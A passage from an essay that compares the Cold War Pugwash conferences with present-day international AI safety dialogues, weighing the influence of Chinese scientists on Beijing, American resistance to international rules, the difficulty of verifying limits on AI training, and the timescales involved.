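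Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and they expect the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues. American officials were sometimes wary of being seen with Pugwash, and Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided it for fear of political attacks over contact with communists. Yet the same administration negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the agreements for which Noema gives Pugwash some credit. Either the scientists' ideas reached the White House by other routes, or the treaty would have been negotiated without them.

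Historians whom Guest and colleagues cite found that Pugwash participants never really put national loyalties aside, though they liked to say that scientists could. The historians also found that this belief helped preserve goodwill when relations between the two blocs were bad. That is a more modest achievement than a treaty, and IDAIS could plausibly match it.

If Evangelista is right, Pugwash could succeed even though its Western members did not speak for Washington, because its Soviet members could get a hearing in Moscow. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes Yao and Xue will influence Beijing. But in the 1960s American leaders already wanted a test ban and, later, limits on missile defence, so persuading Soviet leaders to want them too mattered a great deal. On AI, the American government is the one that most firmly rejects international rules, and it could continue to do so even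 if Chinese scientists persuaded Beijing to accept every red line.

AI is also harder to limit than nuclear testing was. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could decide for themselves to stop testing them, whereas most advanced AI is built by private companies whose investors expect a return. Other countries can detect the fallout from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the 1963 treaty left them out because the two sides could not agree on inspections. A training run in a data centre produces nothing comparable that a foreign government could detect from a distance, so a ban on dangerous AI systems would face the inspection problem from the start.

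The other difficulty is time. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the treaty on missile defence came fifteen years after it. On the same schedule, a first agreement after Ditchley would come in 2029 and a second in 2038. By then, according to the forecast Bengio gave the Security Council, AI might already have surpassed most people at most cognitive tasks.
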